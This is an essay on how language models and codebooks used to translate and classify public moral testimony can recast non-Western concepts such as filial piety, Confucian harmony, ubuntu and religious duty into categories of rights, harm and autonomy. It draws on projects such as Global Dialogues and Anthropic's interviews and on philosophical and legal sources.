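# How language models recast non-Western moral concepts as rights, harm and autonomy when they process public input

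## Where language models handle moral input, and what recasting means

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that read and write text. Governments, companies and non-profit organisations now use them to translate, sort and help summarise what large numbers of people say about how things ought to be. Many of these people come from moral traditions in which duties follow from a person's place in a family, a community or a faith. The headings used to sort their answers may instead come from a vocabulary of individual rights, protection from harm and personal autonomy. Recasting an answer in that vocabulary can change its meaning, and researchers have begun to ask how often this happens and how it affects the results.

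In an invented example, a man answers a question about the care of old people with "I care for my mother because I am her son; it is not mine to choose." A model classifies his answer as "supports elder wellbeing and personal choice".

The label preserves part of what he said. He does look after his mother, he seems to approve of doing so, and she is presumably better off for it. But "personal choice" reverses his meaning, because he denied having a choice and is now recorded as favouring one. "Elder wellbeing" less visibly changes his reason for caring, which was that he is her son. It substitutes the good that care does for old people, a reason he never gave, and one for which a hired nurse would do as well as he does, perhaps better.

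The list of headings can distort a comment even when the model makes no error. "Personal choice" is a plain error, and a careful human reader with the same list would avoid it. But if the list has no heading for family duty, "supports elder wellbeing" may be the best heading available. Every careful reader would pick it, and a model that picked it too would agree perfectly with them, even though the heading leaves out the son's reason.

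Three terms help distinguish recasting from simple error. A *source concept* is a moral idea as understood in the speaker's tradition, such as xiao, the Chinese term for filial piety. A *liberal-individualist category* is one in which the separate person is the basic unit and moral judgments rest on that person's rights, choices or protection from harm. *Recasting* is restating a source concept in a category that changes who owes what to whom, or why.

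### Five steps from an answer to a finding

A language model can now collect people's answers by drafting the questions, holding the conversation and choosing what to ask next. Because no research team reads dozens of languages, a model or other translation software then often does most of the translation.

The third step, coding, means assigning labels from a list to passages of text so that someone can count them. The *codebook* contains the list, a definition of each label and the rules for using it. For example, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States) wrote the chatbot replies they would have preferred to receive. The codebook had four value dimensions, fixed in advance, and a *residual code*, a label for passages that no other category fits. Coding by hand is slow and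 expensive, especially across languages, which is a large part of the appeal of using a model.

In the fourth step, summarising, a person or a model writes a short account of what the answers have in common. This is sometimes a *group statement*, a sentence meant to express a view that many participants share. The last step is *aggregation*, which combines many people's coded answers or votes into one result, such as a percentage.

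Each step works from the previous step's output. If a translator turns "not mine to choose" into "my own decision", the coder can't recover the original meaning from the translation, and whoever counts the labels may never see the sentences.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research lab, runs a series of online discussions in which people around the world say what they want from AI. In its announcement of the series, *Global Dialogues*, the lab invites AI companies, governments and civil society groups to contribute questions. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven rounds with between 971 and 1,280 participants each, about 7,500 people in all. *Democracy and AI*, the lab's review of 2025, reports over 10,000 participants for six rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the other count.

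Banks (2025) describes the workflow in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a promotional piece written for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants. Software translates the questions into seven languages, and people adapt the wording to each region. Participants type their answers in their own language on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, which automatically translates every answer for everyone else. Participants vote on one another's answers, and a predictive algorithm ranks the answers by consensus.

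Remesh states in its guidance that participants vote on translated versions of each other's answers, and that moderators see all the answers in one primary language. Participants who vote to agree with the son's sentence may therefore be agreeing with a machine translation of it, and he has no obvious way to find out what they read.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which used the same platform with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes two kinds of vote. A participant either agrees or disagrees with a single answer, or chooses between two. No participant votes on every answer, so the grid of participants and answers has gaps, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. The predictive algorithm is presumably meant to fill them. The answers that rank highest have support across groups that the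 organisers define beforehand.

It is less certain whether a model also codes or summarises the answers in Global Dialogues. Remesh advertises automatic coding, thematic analysis and summaries, and has recently added syntheses written by a language model. But the Collective Intelligence Project's description of its method mentions AI only for facilitation and translation, and nothing in that review indicates that the project bought the other features. Translation is therefore the most clearly documented step at which a machine processes speakers' words before people judge them.

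The same review names Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of the results. Agnew, the organisation's research director, writes that the answers now serve as "ground truth" for evaluating models, meaning that evaluators score a model's predictions of what a given population thinks against them. If some of those answers have been recast, a model that reproduces the recasting will score well.

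None of this depends on who takes part, because even a perfectly representative sample could go through the same translation and the same list of headings. The sample also has its own problems. Hadfield and Konya score its match to the world's population by country, gender and age at 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the best possible sample of a thousand people would reach about 0.79.

Public bodies work with similar tools. The United Nations has held discussions on Remesh since 2020, including some during the ceasefire negotiations in Libya. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a policy-making process that combined Remesh with tools built on GPT-4. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* describes a town assembly in Luxembourg where software transcribed the discussion at each table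 and translated it live.

### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives its model far more of the work. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and within a week 80,508 people from 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude asked a set list of questions and chose its own follow-ups. Classifiers built on Claude then assigned each respondent one main wish from a list of nine, but could assign several labels for worries. Claude also selected representative quotations.

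According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude drafts the interview guide, and human researchers finalise it and help to validate and interpret the findings. Still, a model is involved at nearly every stage, from the first draft of the questions to the choice of quotations. In a second Anthropic report on the same interviews, the model's labels fed directly into a statistic. Claude coded whether respondents saw their own jobs as threatened by AI, and the analysts fitted a line to the coded answers. The share of people reporting a threat was 1.3 points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's exposure to AI.

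One of the nine wishes, "Financial independence", is close to the example of the invented son. The study defines it as financial freedom or economic security, and its examples include passive income and escape from economic constraints. The label fits 9.7% of respondents worldwide and 15% in East Asia, the highest share of any region. When Anthropic's researchers read the quotations, they found that people in East Asia often tied the wish to family obligations and filial piety. One Korean respondent needed money for parents' retirement. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude instead that East Asians are unusually keen on financial freedom. The same label also covers an entrepreneur in Honduras who hopes to relax while AI "builds the wealth".

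Claude followed the codebook when it labelled the Korean answer, since the definition includes economic security and a funded retirement is a kind of security. But "independence" suggests freedom from constraints, and this respondent wanted the means to meet an obligation to parents. For people with that motive the label changes the reason, so it counts as a mild case of recasting under the definition given earlier. The rule of one wish per person makes this worse, because a wish that is both financial and filial can be recorded as only one of the two, and the list has no filial option. To its credit, the study examined the reasons behind the label and published them, but it gives no number, so readers can't tell from the report how much of the 15% is about parents.

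The interviews were also about AI, and the respondents already used it. Nobody asked them what they owe their families. Filial duty came up as the reason behind a wish, and a codebook for wishes has no category for such a reason.

### What recasting is not

Four different things can happen to the son's sentence, and only one of them is recasting.

| What goes into the record | What happened |
|---|---|
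| "I am fond of my mother because I am her son" | Mistranslation: "care for" has become a feeling |
| "Looks after a parent" | Omission: the duty and its reason are missing, but nothing is false |
| "Believes that family roles create duties" | Ordinary abstraction: less detail, with the duty and its reason intact |
| "Supports elder wellbeing" | Recasting: the care remains and the reason for it is a new one |

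A bilingual reader can find a mistranslation by comparing the original sentence with the translated one. Recasting can happen within a single language, as with the son's sentence, which was in English from the start. It can also happen after a flawless translation. A translator who renders a word for duty as a word for preference has both mistranslated and recast it.

The line between omission and recasting is harder to draw. As a topic heading, "elder wellbeing" might only mean that the answer concerns old people, which is true. "Supports elder wellbeing" is a position, and the reader may then supply a reason for it. A workable test is to read the label without the original sentence and ask who owes what to whom, and why. The label omits part of the speaker's view if it leaves that question open, and recasts his view if it implies a different answer from his.

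Abstraction is unavoidable. Nobody can compare 80,000 interviews without putting unlike answers under one heading, and a heading that kept every difference would be of no use. So the question is when compression does damage, and Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, offers the most explicit answer so far. The paper's term is "ontological flattening", which covers the conversion of contested, local meanings into a restricted technical category that passes for neutral. A diagnosis requires four conditions:

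1. The source concept is situated, contested, dependent on context or specific to a history.
2. The AI system fixes it in a restricted category, proxy, metric, benchmark target or rule of aggregation.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, turns into noise, or stays out of reach of whoever interprets the data later.
4. The people affected have no meaningful standing to contest or revise the category, before or after its use.

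Mushkani considers compression acceptable when the system has a limited scope, its makers document their reasons, known alternatives and dissent stay on record, and the people affected can appeal or have the category revised. Mushkani also separates misclassification, which is an error relative to a set of labels, from flattening, which concerns what justifies using that set. "Personal choice" was a misclassification, while "supports elder wellbeing" may be flattening because it came from a codebook with no label for family duty.

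It is only a candidate for flattening because the third and fourth conditions depend on facts about the project. If the son's sentence stays attached to its label, a later reader can recover his reason, much as Anthropic's researchers recovered the filial motive from their quotations. The fourth condition is about power more than meaning. If the son could see his label and have it removed, there would be no flattening by Mushkani's test, but until he objected the record would give a reason that was never his. In a looser sense, flattening is the loss of distinctions when varied, contested meanings are put into a few fixed categories that pass for neutral. Recasting is one form of that loss. A right of appeal does not remove it, although an appeal may get it corrected.

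Mushkani's evidence comes from three cases in urban design, which cover images of public spaces, the inclusivity of streets, and a test of how models read city scenes. In the first, participants produced 634 concepts of what makes a public space good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and majority voting turned judgments on those criteria into preferences between pairs of images, although "neutral" remained a common verdict. This is a recognisable kind of compression, but the material is not moral testimony, and Mushkani says that the cases motivate the framework without validating it. Applying the four conditions to filial duty is therefore an argument by analogy. Moral testimony should be easier to check in one respect, because the son gave his reason in words and anyone who still has his sentence can compare the label with it. A photograph of a street comes with no statement of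 what makes it welcoming.

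## What filial duty, harmony, Ubuntu and religious duty claim

To compare a label with the sentence behind it, a reader has to know what the sentence claims. Five questions make the earlier test of who owes what to whom, and why, more exact:

1. Who owes something?
2. To whom?
3. On what ground?
4. Can anyone waive the duty?
5. What counts as a breach?

The invented son answered the first three questions by saying that he owes care to his mother because he is her son. He only partly answered the fourth, since he thinks he can't release himself from the duty but did not say whether she could release him. The fourth question matters because some philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, think the mark of a right is that its holder can insist on it or give it up, as a lender can forgive a loan. A duty that no living person can waive does not fit that account of rights well.

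The answers below come from classical texts and from the philosophers and judges who interpret them. They give a standard for checking labels, but they do not show what a particular respondent meant. Someone in Seoul who wants money for a parent's retirement may never have read Confucius, and people disagree about who may speak for a tradition.

### Filial duty

Book 2 of *The Analects*, the collection of sayings traditionally ascribed to Confucius, has a series of short exchanges about xiao. According to Eno (2015), in *Analects of Confucius*, modern scholars think that the text came together over two to three centuries and that little of it reliably records Confucius's own words.

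In *Analects* 2.5, Meng Yizi asks about xiao, and Confucius replies, "Never disobey." When Confucius's driver asks what he meant, he explains that children should follow li, which means ritual and, more widely, proper conduct, in serving their parents while they live, burying them and sacrificing to them. So what sounds like a rule of obedience is a rule about proper conduct, and it still applies after the parents die. In passage 1.11 of the translation *The Analects of Confucius*, a real son keeps to his father's ways for three years after his father's death.

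In Analects 2.7, Confucius complains that people now take xiao to mean being able to look after their parents. He says that dogs and horses are looked after too, and that without respect there is no difference between caring for parents and caring for animals. The label "supports elder wellbeing" records only the care, which Confucius thought was not enough to count as xiao, and leaves out the respect.

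A passage's meaning can depend heavily on the translator, as Analects 2.6 shows. In the modern version, Confucius answers "Let your mother and father need be concerned only for your health", which tells children to give their parents nothing else to worry about. James Legge's nineteenth-century version, which Standard Ebooks republishes, has "Parents are anxious lest their children should be sick." This describes how parents feel and leaves the reader to work out the duty. On a third reading, also ancient, children worry about their parents' illnesses. A model coding English versions of these three readings could reasonably label each one differently.

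Analects 13.18 is the hardest passage to fit to any list of labels. A governor boasts of an upright man in his district who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover for each other, and that uprightness lies in doing so. *《论语》(三)中·英对照版*, a Chinese and English edition, translates the verb as "conceals". Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers "does not disclose", which requires only silence, whereas concealing the theft might also require hiding the sheep.

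Huang calls the passage controversial, understandably, since Confucius never mentions the sheep's owner. A coder who works with rights or harm would start with the owner and probably record the son's silence as a failure of honesty, but Confucius considers the son's testimony the breach of duty. The father also owes his son the same silence.

Xiao can require a son to object when his father is wrong, so the label "obeys parents" also recasts it, in a communal direction. A coder who wanted to avoid liberal vocabulary might well choose that label. In the Chinese Text Project's *谏诤*, the chapter on remonstrance from the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether simply following a father's orders counts as filial piety. "What words are these!" the Master answers, twice. He then praises ministers who save a ruler's kingdom by objecting to his mistakes, and the chapter asks the same of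 sons. Huang also applies remonstrance to the sheep case, where the son who keeps quiet in public should still try to put his father right.

A rights label, such as "elders have a right to care", shows that parents can expect something. It omits the tie between parent and child, because a public nursing home could satisfy the right. A harm label, such as "protects the old from neglect", covers minimum material care but omits respect and everything owed to dead parents. An autonomy label can at best record that the child is willing. None of these passages provides for releasing the child from the duty, and dead parents cannot grant a release.

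### Harmony

The Chinese word he, or harmony, often appears near xiao. In Analects 13.23, its opposite is tong, or sameness: the gentleman harmonises without being the same, while the petty man is the same without harmonising. English readers, however, tend to take harmony to mean an absence of conflict.

A story in the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle of early China, distinguishes harmony from mere agreement. A duke says that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying disagrees, because the courtier only approves whatever the duke approves. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, which a cook makes by balancing fish and meat with vinegar, salt and plum, and says that nobody would eat water seasoned with water. A good minister, on this view, points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes, so that the plan improves. Chenyang Li, a philosopher who has done much to revive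 the idea, builds on such passages in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014). He treats harmony as a continuing adjustment among things that differ and may conflict.

The five questions are awkward to answer for harmony. Everyone in a set of relationships has a duty to maintain it, and rulers and advisers have a greater duty than others. They owe this duty to one another and to the whole they form, so no single party could waive it. The duty exists because a good order consists of different parts in the right relation. Open strife breaches it, but so does agreeing just to please a superior or to get a meeting over with.

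Suppose a respondent writes, "For the sake of harmony I told my uncle he was wrong." A harm-prevention label such as "avoids conflict" describes the opposite of what the respondent did. "Supports free expression" describes the conduct better, since the respondent did speak up, but it changes the reason from the good of the family to the speaker's right to speak. Even "values social cohesion", which sounds sympathetic to the tradition, leaves out the disagreement unless the codebook defines it carefully.

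The differences that classical writers had in mind when they discussed harmony were hierarchical, between ruler and minister, father and son, and husband and wife, and a critic may fairly ask who chose the hierarchy. After the Chinese leadership adopted the slogan of a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, internet users also began to joke that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. A respondent who writes "harmony" today may mean that differences should be combined, as in Yan Ying's soup, or that people should keep quiet. A coder needs the rest of the answer to tell which.

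### Ubuntu

Ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, means roughly "humanness." People often pair it with the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Kamga finds it hard to define, partly because it does not translate easily into English or other Western languages.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in Johannesburg, made the best-known attempt to state it as a theory in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), of which a revised edition appears in Ukpokolo (2017), *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*. His method was to collect twelve moral judgments and look for the one principle that explains them all. Six are common in Africa and the West alike, for example that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to deceive. The other six are, in his view, more common among people south of the Sahara:

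- to seek consensus when making policy
- to put reconciliation before retribution
- to create wealth by cooperating more than by competing
- to share it by need more than by individual rights
- to take part in the community's life and rituals
- to marry and have children

Metz describes these as tendencies and warns that not every African society holds them, let alone every person. To illustrate sharing by need, he quotes a saying that if the milk of your first cow is enough for you, you are expected under ubuntu to give away the milk of the second. Metz thinks people in the West would more often call that gift generous than obligatory.

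He then tests six readings of ubuntu that he finds in the literature.

| Reading | An action is right if it | Metz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | respects the dignity of persons | If dignity means autonomy, it can't explain duties of ritual or reconciliation; if it means life, it can't explain why lying is wrong |
| Welfare | promotes the well-being of others | It permits theft or discrimination for the greater good |
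| Welfare with rights | promotes well-being without violating rights | Consensus and tradition matter even when they are inefficient ways to raise welfare |
| Self-realisation | develops the agent's own social nature | The basic reason to help others becomes what it does for the helper |
| Solidarity | supports groups whose survival is at risk | Many duties, such as keeping promises, have nothing to do with survival |
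| Harmony | produces harmony and reduces discord | It is too vague until someone defines harmony |

The first four readings look much like labels in an ordinary codebook, but they come from people who know the tradition well. The Ghanaian philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye both explain African morality in terms of human welfare. Metz's *Developing African Political Philosophy* quotes a passage on the Akan people of Ghana in which Gyekye identifies the good with the welfare of society. Metz remarks that it is odd for so many interpreters to base an ethic known for communitarianism on something inside the individual. So a coder who files ubuntu under "wellbeing" may be following Gyekye, and the label, though open to argument, is not wrong just because it sounds liberal.

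Metz defends the sixth reading, which leaves harmony undefined, and defines harmony as shared identity combined with good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and coordinate their efforts towards common ends. They have good-will when they care about one another, help one another for the other's sake, and feel glad or sorry depending on how the other fares. Workers and managers in a firm may share an identity without much good-will, while two strangers who secretly send each other gifts have good-will without a shared identity. In this early version, an action is right to the extent that it promotes shared identity and good-will together, and wrong to the extent that it fails to do so and encourages division and ill-will.

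Harmony in Metz's account of Ubuntu differs from the Chinese idea, although both are translated as "harmony". Metz's harmony is close to friendship and prizes people becoming "of one mind", which Yan Ying might have seen as mere sameness, like adding water to water. An analyst whose codebook has a single entry for "harmony" would merge the two ideas and might then report that Chinese and South African respondents agree.

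Some breaches of ubuntu harm nobody and restrict nobody's choices. Metz retells a study, reported by the philosopher Augustine Shutte, of German and African nuns in one convent. After the day's chores and prayers, the German nuns often went on knitting or sewing, while the African nuns sat and talked. Each group thought the other morally lacking. The African nuns complained that the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people. A model with labels only for harm, rights and autonomy would have to assign that complaint to the residual code.

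Metz (2011) makes the same point in theoretical terms, arguing that actions are wrong because they fail to respect friendship or the capacity for it, and that harm and lost autonomy do not fully explain what makes them wrong. The 2011 version also replaces the duty to promote friendly relationships with a duty to honour them. A duty to promote them could justify a doctor in killing one healthy person and giving her organs to three others, since more relationships would survive.

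Two features of the theory limit its use as a standard for coding. First, Metz stipulates that its foundations exclude God and the ancestors, but Godfrey Onah, whom he quotes, holds that God ordained harmonious life in a community. Even a label written by Metz would therefore omit part of the basis for the moral view of a respondent who agreed with Onah. Second, Metz says that he is constructing a principle and does not claim that anyone has held it before. Mogobe Ramose, a leading philosopher of ubuntu, has objected to using this analytic method to understand ubuntu. For Ramose, to be human is to affirm one's own humanity by recognising that of others and building humane relations with them. This is more an account of what a person is than a rule for sorting actions.

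### Ubuntu in the death penalty case

South African judges have had to interpret ubuntu in terms of rights. The Constitutional Court case *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995) concerned two men whom a lower court had convicted on four counts of murder and sentenced to death. The interim Constitution then in force referred to "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation" in a closing passage about the divisions of apartheid (quoted in Himonga, Taylor and Pope, 2013).

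The Constitutional Court of South Africa struck down the death penalty. According to the Court's synopsis, its president, Arthur Chaskalson, based the majority judgment on the rights to life and dignity. He held that retribution could not carry the same weight as those rights, and that nobody had shown that execution deterred murder materially better than life imprisonment. He also considered the penalty's arbitrariness and the possibility of error. The synopsis lists nine separate concurrences. Six of the judges invoked ubuntu, though none found it easy to define.

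Justice Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that human rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person, and that this is no different from what the spirit of ubuntu embraces. Metz, in his chapter in Ukpokolo, quotes the remark as an example of interpreting ubuntu in terms of dignity. He adds that she need not have meant dignity in Kant's sense, as the capacity for reasoned choice, because she also described life and dignity as two sides of the same coin and said that ubuntu embodies both.

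The two arguments reach the same verdict but answer the five questions differently. In the argument from rights, the state owes the condemned man his life because he is a person, and executing him breaches that duty. In an argument from ubuntu, the community and the offender have duties to each other because their lives are bound together, and vengeance breaches those duties even when the law allows it. Life imprisonment satisfies a right not to be executed, but it may still fall short under ubuntu by doing nothing to repair the relationships the crime damaged between the offender, the victims' families and their neighbours.

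The final Constitution of 1996 dropped the word "ubuntu". Ramalekana, in *The Uses of Ubuntu under the South African Constitution*, a post of March 2026, argues that the courts have since mostly described ubuntu as similar to values already in the text, especially dignity. She finds this under-theorised because it avoids a confrontation between ubuntu's communal thrust and the more individualistic way South African lawyers understand dignity, equality and freedom. Her criticism is close to a charge of recasting, though it concerns experienced judges who had months to think and used no language model. She still sees their efforts as an opening through which African ideas might change the law. On her account, Ramose is less hopeful and thinks that ubuntu cannot fit under a constitution that makes the conqueror's worldview supreme.

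The same ambiguity occurs in ordinary testimony. The report of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, hosted by SABC, prints a speaker's plea to help people throw their weapons away. "We do have this duty to each other", the speaker says, explaining that the people's survival depends on cooperation, and ends by saying that every person's life is too precious. A coder with a heading for the right to life could reasonably file the plea there, and the final count would then not record the duty.

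### Religious duty

Robert Cover, an American legal scholar, wrote in "Obligation" (1987) that when people asked him about Judaism and human rights, he first thought the categories were wrong. Jewish law can express human worth, he argued, but its central word is mitzvah, which literally means commandment and more generally an obligation that rests on someone. He traced the language of rights to the story of the social contract, in which separate individuals agree to form a society, and the language of commandments to the story of Sinai, where God imposed them on all of Israel, including generations not yet born.

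Cover pointed out that a right to education leaves open who must provide it, whereas Jewish law begins with the people who must teach the child or pay a teacher. He still saw a use for rights, because they developed as a defence against powerful states, while Jewish law developed for most of its history without such a state.

The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs likewise says that, in the traditional Jewish view, obligation comes from covenants with God. According to an essay in Jewish Currents, the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas goes further and holds that receiving the law at Sinai means carrying it out before consciously accepting it. The son who said that caring for his mother was not his to choose expressed a similar view of duty.

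Other scholars of Jewish law reject the contrast. Rosensweig and Mermelstein, in *Rights and Duties in Jewish Law*, argue that rights are central to it. They draw on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a right and a duty are two ends of one relation. If a borrower owes a lender money, for example, the lender has a right to be paid. They also argue that some commandments make most sense as protections for individuals, and that a duty to obey God's law does not mean the law contains only duties. Mayse and Bamberger, in *Revisiting a Jurisprudence of Obligation*, are sympathetic to Cover's essay but keep rights as a key legal concept and warn against romanticizing Jewish thought.

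Hohfeld's point works well for debts but less well for the Sabbath, because it is hard to name a human being who holds the matching right. Nobody can excuse a Jew from the commandments in general, but the Talmud allows a father to waive the honour his children owe him, even though honouring parents is a commandment.

Islamic jurists distinguish the claims of God (huquq Allah) from the claims of persons (huquq al-'ibad). No human being can waive the duty to pray, which is owed to God, but a creditor can forgive a debt and a murder victim's family can give up its claim to retaliation. Some cases involve both kinds of claim. The schools of law disagree, for example, about a false accusation of unlawful sex, which some treat mainly as an offence against God and others as an injury that the accused person can pardon.

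The Arabic word in both phrases is the plural of haqq, and "right" is a standard translation of haqq. In translation, a respondent who writes that fasting is a haqq of God may therefore seem to the coder to be talking about rights. That category is wrong even though the translation is correct, because God holds this right and the respondent owes the fast.

Dharma, a central term of Hindu ethics, ties much of duty to a person's position. The classical texts assign different duties to the four social classes and to the stages of life, along with duties common to everyone, such as truthfulness and non-violence. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna does not want to fight his own relatives, and Krishna tells him that it is better to do one's own dharma badly than another's well. A coder who records Arjuna's reluctance as a concern about protection from harm captures his objection but leaves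 out Krishna's reply. A person's position may also be a caste, and B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an "untouchable" caste and led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked caste-based duty from the standpoint of those at the bottom. Respondents who mention dharma may support or oppose such duties, or may only mean that people should do their jobs.

For all three traditions, the most likely liberal label is "values religious freedom". Suppose a woman says "I fast because God commands it." The label reflects the importance of her religion and implies that others should leave her alone to practise it, but it also turns a command into an option. She may well favour religious freedom, but she did not say so, and someone who opposed it could have said the same thing.

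### Rights with a different ground

The Jewish debate has close parallels in African and Confucian philosophy, and both affect which labels are fair. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, argued in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984) that a human being becomes a person through the community and can fail to become one. He treated rights as secondary to duties to the group. Gyekye thought this too radical. Metz's chapter describes a moderate communitarianism in which duties to the community are still prominent but may not override individual rights, which the community recognises or ought to recognise.

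Metz (2011) tries to derive human rights from ubuntu. He rejects the idea that people's dignity depends on how well they live with others, because a scoundrel would then have less dignity than Nelson Mandela. A prisoner in solitary confinement would have none, even though the confinement insults her dignity. He concludes that dignity must rest on the capacity for community, which nearly everyone has, whether or not they use it well. On his account, violating a human right means seriously degrading that capacity, usually by treating someone in a very unfriendly way when they have done nothing comparable. Slavery and torture are clear examples. He derives freedom of movement and belief from the claim that a shared life has value only if people join it and stay in it voluntarily.

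If the argument works, someone could hold an ubuntu ethic and sincerely support every item in South Africa's Bill of Rights. Oyowe (2013) replies that it fails. He argues that a theory that makes communal harmony the most fundamental value cannot also secure individual freedom, because freedom would always serve some other end. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, also doubts the derivation of human rights and asks in what sense the theory is African. Oyowe's objection seems strongest where friendship and freedom conflict, as when a person wants to leave the community. A right to leave that is based on the value of voluntary ties does protect that person, but a community could decide that this particular tie is worth keeping anyway.

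Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, makes a more cautious case for Confucian rights. He argues that people in a healthy family act from affection and a sense of their roles, and that someone who constantly cited rights against a brother would already have damaged the relationship. Rights are a fallback for when relationships fail. An old woman whose children abandon her can then demand support, and a reading of Confucius that left her with nothing would be a poor one. On this view, a rights label accurately describes only what people can claim once a relationship has failed. A respondent who says "of course children must support their parents, and the law should make them" belongs under both rights and filial duty.

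Liberal thought also contains many duties. Kant's ethics is largely about duties, including duties to oneself that nobody else can waive. Rawls holds that everyone has natural duties, such as mutual aid, whether or not they have agreed to them. Mill says in *On Liberty* that society may rightly compel a person to give evidence in court, which supports the governor's view, against Confucius, that a son should testify if his father steals a sheep. According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, people in early seventeenth-century America understood rights as liberties that derived from prior obligations.

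Mentioning a duty or a right therefore doesn't show whether a speaker is a liberal. Liberals and non-liberals differ in which moral ideas they treat as basic and which they explain by others. A liberal can agree that the son must look after his mother, but will tend to explain this by her needs, by what she gave up for him, or by the expectations he let her form. For the son, being her son is reason enough. Both would agree that children should care for their parents, and political philosophers have defended this kind of agreement on conclusions without agreement on reasons. But the record misrepresents one of them if it gives the other's reason for both.

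Because rights and duties are correlated in Hohfeld's sense, a codebook label that mentions rights can distort filial duty less than one that mentions only wellbeing. "Parents have a right to their children's care" still shows who owes the care and who is owed it. It changes only the emphasis, perhaps the basis of the duty, and whether the parents seem able to waive it. "Supports elder wellbeing" leaves out the children who owe the care.

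### The four concepts side by side

The entries for Ubuntu follow Metz except on waiver, which his theory does not directly cover. The entries for religious duty combine three traditions that differ from one another.

| Question | Filial duty (xiao) | Harmony (he) | Ubuntu | Religious duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes? | Children, with some duties of parents in return | Everyone in a relationship, rulers and advisers most | Every person | The believer or the religious community; under dharma, often the holder of a role |
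| To whom? | Parents, living and dead | One another and the whole they form | Other people; how far beyond family and community is open | God, often with other people as beneficiaries; under dharma, also the social and cosmic order |
| On what ground? | Being their child | Good order needs different parts in the right relation | The worth of friendly relationships and of the capacity for them | Covenant, command or position in life |
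| Can anyone waive it? | The Analects passages provide no release | No single person can | Perhaps a particular favour, but hardly the relationship | Not what is due to God; people can often waive what is due to them |
| What counts as a breach? | Care without respect, neglect of the rites, testifying against a father | Strife, and also agreement for its own sake | Division, ill-will, keeping apart from others | Disobedience or omission, even if it harms nobody |

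## Choosing the categories

If a codebook has no heading for family duty, a model may have to recast that duty as something else even when it makes no error, so the source of the headings matters. Teams tend to borrow headings from moral psychology rather than invent their own. Researchers in that field use the lists to explain why people judge as they do, or to compare populations in surveys.

Three invented statements can be used to compare the lists. A son says, "I care for my mother because I am her son; it is not mine to choose." A woman says, "I fast because God commands it." For Ubuntu, a farmer adapts the saying about cows that Metz quotes and says, "I owe my neighbours the milk of my second cow, because a person is a person through other persons."

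### Where the lists come from

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed Moral Foundations Theory in 2004, after reviewing evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for concerns on which many cultures might build their moralities. The theory began with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It classes care and fairness as "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and the other three as "binding", because they hold groups together. The list as a whole is therefore not liberal, and it encouraged psychologists to look beyond harm and fairness. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25 populations to revise the list. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The paper split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), making six foundations.

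None of the six categories is about family, although Atari and colleagues included family in the material for their new questionnaire. Their supplement lists the 116 statements they started from, with loyalty to one's family under loyalty, and honouring ancestors and obeying parents under authority. They later gave a shorter set to 971 people in the United States, India and Iran, and ran a factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. A loading near 0 means a statement has little connection to a factor, and one near 1 means a very close connection. The statement that people should stay loyal to their families had a loading of 0.42 on the factor that included obedience to parents, and only 0.20 on the factor for loyalty to country. The loadings are modest, but they suggest that respondents connected family loyalty with respect for parents more than with patriotism.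 That combination looks rather like xiao, which the theory splits between loyalty and authority.

Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other, and a later version divides them into nineteen. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, which would cover the son's care for his mother. But Schwartz's original survey put "honouring of parents and elders" under conformity, which he defined as restraint from upsetting others or breaking social norms. The list therefore separates care for parents from respect for them, which Confucius criticised people for doing in Analects 2.7.

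The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues used interviews in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar to distinguish three ethics. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice, the ethic of community concerns duty, role and interdependence, and the ethic of divinity concerns sacred order, sin and purity. Moral Foundations Theory built partly on this work. Atari and colleagues retell Shweder's finding that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. They explain the rule by purity, since death is considered polluting, and praise the theory for linking such local practices to a few widely shared intuitions. That is a reasonable aim for a theory, but a coder who records the rule only as "purity" leaves out the son's duty to his father.

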